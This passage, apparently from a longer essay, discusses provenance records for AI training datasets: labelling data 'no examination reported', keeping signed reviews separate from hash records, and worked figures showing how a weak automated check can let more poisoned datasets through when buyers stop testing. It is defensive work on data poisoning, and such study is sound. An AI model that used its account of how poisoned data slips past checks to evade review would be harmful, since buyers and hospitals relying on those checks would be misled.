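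The other option is to accept the dataset and label it "not examined". Suppose that 1% of 10,000 datasets are poisoned, and that reviewers examine 2,000 chosen without regard to quality. As in the earlier example, their test catches 90% of poisoned datasets and wrongly rejects 1% of clean ones. If the tool records the datasets that pass and the unexamined ones without distinguishing them, a buyer faces about a 0.8% chance that a given recorded dataset is poisoned. With labels, the buyer can see that the chance is about 0.1% for a dataset that passed and 1% for an unexamined one. The label helps buyers decide which datasets to check, though it doesn't make any dataset safer.

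Most datasets would probably start with the label "not examined", and people might stop noticing it. This drawback is less serious if software can read the label. Kainan and Hershman propose a useful division of labour for records of AI agents' work. The agent's software environment captures what happened, and a separate system decides whether to accept the result before it moves to the next stage. That system doesn't treat missing evidence as a pass. A hospital could use the same approach to block models trained on unexamined data, while a student with the same record could still use them for an experiment.

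Keeping recording separate from checking also protects the record. A dataset's hash remains correct for as long as the file exists, but a judgement that the dataset is sound may change when someone invents a better test. If one signed document contains both, correcting the judgement means replacing the whole document, and a bad judgement may make people doubt the accurate parts too. If the review is a separate document that includes the dataset's hash, the reviewer can withdraw it without affecting the record.

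A recording tool could do some checking itself and report the result, but a weak check can do more harm than good if people rely on it and stop running their own tests. Suppose 100 poisoned datasets each go to a different buyer, and half of the buyers run a test that catches 90% of poisoned datasets. About 55 get through. The tool then adds a check that catches 20%, so 80 reach the buyers. If half of the buyers still run their own test, only 44 get through. But if all of them rely on the tool's approval and stop testing, all 80 get through. In this example, adding the check lets more poisoned datasets through if fewer than about 35% of buyers still test.

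Programmers at MIT mistakenly relied on a network check that covered only part of the data's path. Their experience is a good reason to describe exactly what a tool has checked, but it doesn't justify avoiding checks altogether. A tool can safely refuse a file whose hash is on a list of known malware or abuse images, because the grounds are narrow and clear. For everything else, labelling is the better default, and the organisation that knows how it will use the model should decide what to refuse.

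The label should read "no examination reported" rather than "not examined". AIBoMGen can't detect whether the pipe manufacturer had an expert check its photos before uploading them, so "not examined" could be false. If there was an examination, the record should link to a signed report on who did it, which version they examined, what they looked for and what they found. For the dental model, the entry for the training documents might read "filtered by the developer for spam and duplicates; no search for poisoning reported". The firm still couldn't inspect the documents, but it would know not to treat the developer's signature as evidence that someone had searched them for poisoning.
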